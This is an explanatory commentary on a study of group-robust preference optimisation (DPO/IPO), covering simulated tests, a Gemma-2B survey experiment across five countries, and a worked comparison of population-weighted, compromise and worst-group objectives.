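Ramesh and colleagues first compared group-robust DPO with ordinary DPO and with DPO weighted by inverse group size, which is balanced weighting. They used 300 simulated preference pairs from two groups and repeated each test 20 times:

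- **Different sizes, equally hard groups:** the robust method had only a slightly lower worst-group loss than balanced weighting. In one version with a squared-error loss, known as IPO, the two were identical.
- **Equal sizes, one group harder:** balanced weighting was the same as ordinary DPO, because there was no imbalance to correct. The robust method lowered the worst-group loss.
- **Different sizes, one group harder:** the robust method had a clear advantage over both.

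This matches the earlier result on MultiNLI, but the robust method wasn't always better. In some tests with IPO, it overfitted and chose worse actions for the worst-off group than the unweighted method did, even though its worst-group loss was lower.

The second experiment fine-tuned Gemma-2B with IPO on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. Compared with unweighted IPO, robust training lowered the loss and raised the accuracy for the worst-off country, and narrowed the gap between countries. It gave more weight to groups 2 and 5, whose answers the model predicted worst before preference training.

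Ramesh and colleagues didn't test balanced weighting on these data, but the group sizes suggest it would have done worse. If the groups are numbered in the order the paper lists the countries, groups 2 and 5 are Egypt and Japan, with 570 and 712 examples. Both are larger than average, so inverse-size weighting would have lowered their weight and raised the weight of India (376 examples) and China (309).

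The experiment also treats each country as if it had one opinion. The preferred response is always the country's most popular answer, so a 51% to 49% split counts the same as unanimous agreement. A good result for the worst-off country therefore doesn't measure how well the model matches the views of people who disagree with most of their compatriots.

### The population or the least-satisfied group

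In the survey experiment, every prompt named the country, so the model could learn a different answer for each. Trade-offs between groups then arise only because the model's capacity and training time are limited, and a sufficiently flexible model could satisfy every group. A model that has to give everyone the same answer can't satisfy groups that disagree.

Suppose a prompt has two responses, A and B, and 80% of users always prefer A while 20% always prefer B. Let s be the probability that the trained model assigns to A being better. The majority's loss is −log s and the minority's is −log(1 − s). Minimising the population-weighted average of the two losses gives s = 0.8, and minimising the larger of the two gives s = 0.5.

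Ramesh and colleagues also propose a compromise, which minimises

(1 − χ) × weighted average of the group losses + χ × highest group loss

The developer can use the known population shares as the weights in the average. With the shares in this example, the results are:

| Objective | s | Majority's loss | Minority's loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population weights (χ = 0) | 0.8 | 0.22 | 1.61 | 0.50 |
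| Compromise (χ = 0.25) | 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.59 |
| Least-satisfied group (χ = 1) | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The compromise already reaches s = 0.5 at χ = 0.375, so a value of χ that looks moderate can have the full effect of group DRO. Ramesh and colleagues leave the choice of χ to future work.

For a matter of taste, such as the length of an answer, population weights seem more reasonable. With the worst-group objective, the model learns no preference between A and B, even if the minority is only 1% of users. But the loss records only which response people preferred, not how much it mattered to them. If B avoids an insult to the minority and A is just a little more concise, a developer has good reason to give the minority more weight than its share of users.

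The worst-group objective is also vulnerable to inconsistent answers. Suppose the second group chooses at random instead of always preferring B. Its loss is lowest, at 0.69, when s = 0.5. Group DRO therefore still chooses s = 0.5, and one group's random answers cancel the other group's unanimous preference for A. Minimising the worst regret instead gives s = 0.8. A developer should check how consistently each group answers before training for the least satisfied one.

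Population weights require a target population, which can rarely be determined from the data. India and China have more than four-fifths of the combined population of the five surveyed countries but only 27% of the examples. Ordinary training on these data serves neither the combined population nor the worst-off country. A developer who wants to represent the five populations can calculate the weights from census data, as long as the people surveyed in each country are typical of those who will use the model.
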